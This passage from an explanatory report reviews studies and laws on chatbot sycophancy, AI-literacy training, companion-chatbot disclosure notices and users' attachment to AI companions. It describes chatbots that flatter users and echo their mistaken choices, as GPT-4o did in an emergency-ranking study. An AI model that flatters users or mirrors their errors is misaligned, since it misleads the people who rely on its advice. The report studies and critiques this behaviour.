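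With so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a useful reduction in errors. The researchers also excluded five people who rushed through the longer text, which may have made the groups less comparable.

Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found a similar problem in two image-classification experiments, according to the German research group TRR 318. When an AI adviser was becoming less accurate, urging people to be sceptical of it tended to worsen their performance. With personal advice, the equivalent mistake would be to dismiss a chatbot's sensible suggestion to ring your sister because you have learned that chatbots can't be trusted.

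Practice may help more than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop at a French school in which pupils aged about 13 to 15 tried out prompts, judged the replies and revised their requests. Two days later, 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems; 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. For three of the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information.

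Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers were also modestly better. Pupils' self-ratings again did not reliably predict what they did.

The result is promising, but the school timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less motivated than those who took it. Clerc and colleagues also left sycophancy out of the workshop.

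Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained people to counter chatbot sycophancy. Their 60 participants, who averaged 50 years old and had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by their usefulness for surviving an emergency. They then discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. People who started with worse rankings received worse advice, because the chatbot tended to repeat their mistakes.

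Everyone then watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Half then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the others learned how to avoid flattery by leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. In the quarrel between siblings, a user might ask "What would each of them say about this?" instead of "Isn't she being unreasonable?"

After participants were trained to avoid flattery from the chatbot, it was much less likely to put their wrong choices in exactly the same positions (odds ratio 0.26). But it repeated just as many of those choices overall, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate than those of the group that had learned general tips.

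The experiment was small, and the trained group's chatbot had copied the order of their mistakes more closely to begin with, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. The chatbots may also have repeated mistakes because language models tend to reuse whatever is already in the conversation, rather than to flatter users. Users can't easily prevent this reuse with a polite request for criticism.

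Bogart and colleagues gave trainees in a US Navy robotics course lessons on using and questioning AI. In the second of two groups, which had 13 trainees, quiz scores rose significantly after the lessons (*p* = 0.0002), but scores on a general AI literacy test did not (*p* = 0.28).

The quizzes before and after each lesson were identical, so trainees' later scores may partly reflect memory of the questions. The general test included data-handling terms that the lessons barely emphasised, and trainees did worse on that part afterwards. The sample is too small to show which score better reflects what they learned. A school that relied on either score alone could misjudge whether a course worked.

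### Notices and literacy duties in law

Lawmakers have meanwhile required notices, on the idea that awareness protects people. New York State Legislature's *Section 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do so at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues. The rule took effect in November 2025.

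New York assembly member Alex Bores argues in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people start treating a chatbot as human even when they know it isn't. He says a reminder "interrupts that process" of developing feelings for it.

California's SB 243 is narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22602* requires operators to give a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise believe that a companion chatbot was human. An adult who signs up for a service that is obviously AI might therefore never see the notice.

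The law gives minors more protection. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the user is talking to AI and, at least every three hours, remind them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Most of the law's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. An earlier draft would have required reminders every three hours for all users, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis.

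Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that it requires providers to ensure people know when they are interacting with an AI system such as a chatbot. They ran their trial in the week before the rule took effect and used the EU's own design for labelling AI-generated content. Their results suggest that such a notice will do little to reduce a chatbot's influence over people who already know it is a chatbot. It could still help someone who has been deceived, for example by a scammer's chatbot posing as a potential partner.

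Article 4 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff and others who operate those systems for them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving this responsibility from companies to itself and national governments. The original duty covers people who work with AI, so it would not reach someone who confides in an AI companion at home.

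In an opinion article published in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could even do harm. They point out that people who are close to a chatbot generally know it isn't human and become attached anyway. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius's concern that a reminder could make an isolated person feel "even more alone". The two researchers fear that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in people who want to join the chatbot in its own reality.

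They also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder that no human is listening might encourage these users to reveal more.

These are reasons for caution rather than findings, because the article did not test any reminders. In the trials that did, the bare AI label neither helped nor did measurable harm, but participants talked for only minutes, about politics or a conflict. Few were probably like a lonely person several hours into a conversation with an AI companion. Someone who talks for 40 minutes each evening would also never reach the three-hour reminder.

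The notice's wording could also matter. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says New York's notice also states that the companion can't feel human emotion, but the published section requires only a statement that it is not human. People do differ on whether AI can feel, and relationship-seeking AI strengthened the belief that it can in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A notice about feelings might correct that belief, but it could also be more painful to read.

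### Teaching users or changing the systems

One response to these results is to teach people better. Lessons about one chatbot can carry over to others, including models that people run on their own computers, which no company controls. Teaching also leaves people free to choose the kind of chatbot they want. The political experiments show that even a paragraph can help when it gives people a reason to doubt what they hear.

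One argument for changing the systems is that users are only part of the problem. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace excessive reliance to model features such as sycophancy and human-like language, to interface design, and to users' own biases. Education addresses only users' biases, and it depends on people attending, remembering the lesson and applying it when they are upset. A less flattering chatbot would also protect people who never took the course.

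A study of trained educators shows how much a tool's design can matter. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 87 university educators who built 214 chatbots during an AI literacy course. The platform's template had a place to describe the chatbot's role, and 88% of the chatbots' instructions included a role description. The course also taught educators to have a chatbot reason step by step, but the template had no place for this, and only 2% of the instructions included it. Educators evidently found it easier to fill in a form than to remember a technique. The study had no control group, so it can't show what the course changed.

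Researchers who tested the flattery warnings propose that chatbots should present several perspectives or ask questions before taking a side. In the siblings' case, a chatbot could ask how the sister had explained her position. The man would then have to think about her view, whether or not he recognised flattery. Anthropic reports halving sycophancy in relationship guidance, which suggests that developers can make such changes, but they have a weak commercial incentive to do so if users prefer to be told they are right.

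Laws could supply a stronger intervention than a notice. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would prohibit chatbot features considered unsafe for minors.

Changing a system can also distress people who are attached to it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes Character.AI's ban on minors as a much-needed step that several users experienced as "absolute hell". The researchers found more than 80,000 posts about the end of relationships with AI companions in five Reddit communities. They argue that companies should design such endings carefully, for example by giving users a chance to say goodbye. Users may accept a gradual change in how much a chatbot flatters them more easily than a sudden loss of access, but this is untested.

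The evidence favours changing chatbots over warning users when the danger is flattery, since explicit warnings did little to reduce its influence. Warnings look more useful when someone is using a chatbot to persuade people, because users then gain something by resisting. Developers can also do both, and a short lesson might make users more willing to accept a chatbot that questions them.

### Effects on social bonds

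None of the warning and training experiments described here measured loneliness, contact with other people or satisfaction with relationships. The closest outcome, in the trial of flattery warnings, was willingness to repair a relationship, which did not change significantly. The researchers measured only intention and did not check whether anyone apologised.

A trial that measured loneliness would have to be very large. If a course halved a harm of 0.10 standard deviations, the trial would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

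Researchers could learn more from fewer people by measuring an outcome closer to what the training teaches. They could recruit people who regularly ask a chatbot about their relationships, teach half of them to ask it for the other person's side, and check a month later whether participants in each half had talked to that person. Asking the other person as well would show whether the relationship had improved or the user had only learned to give researchers better answers.
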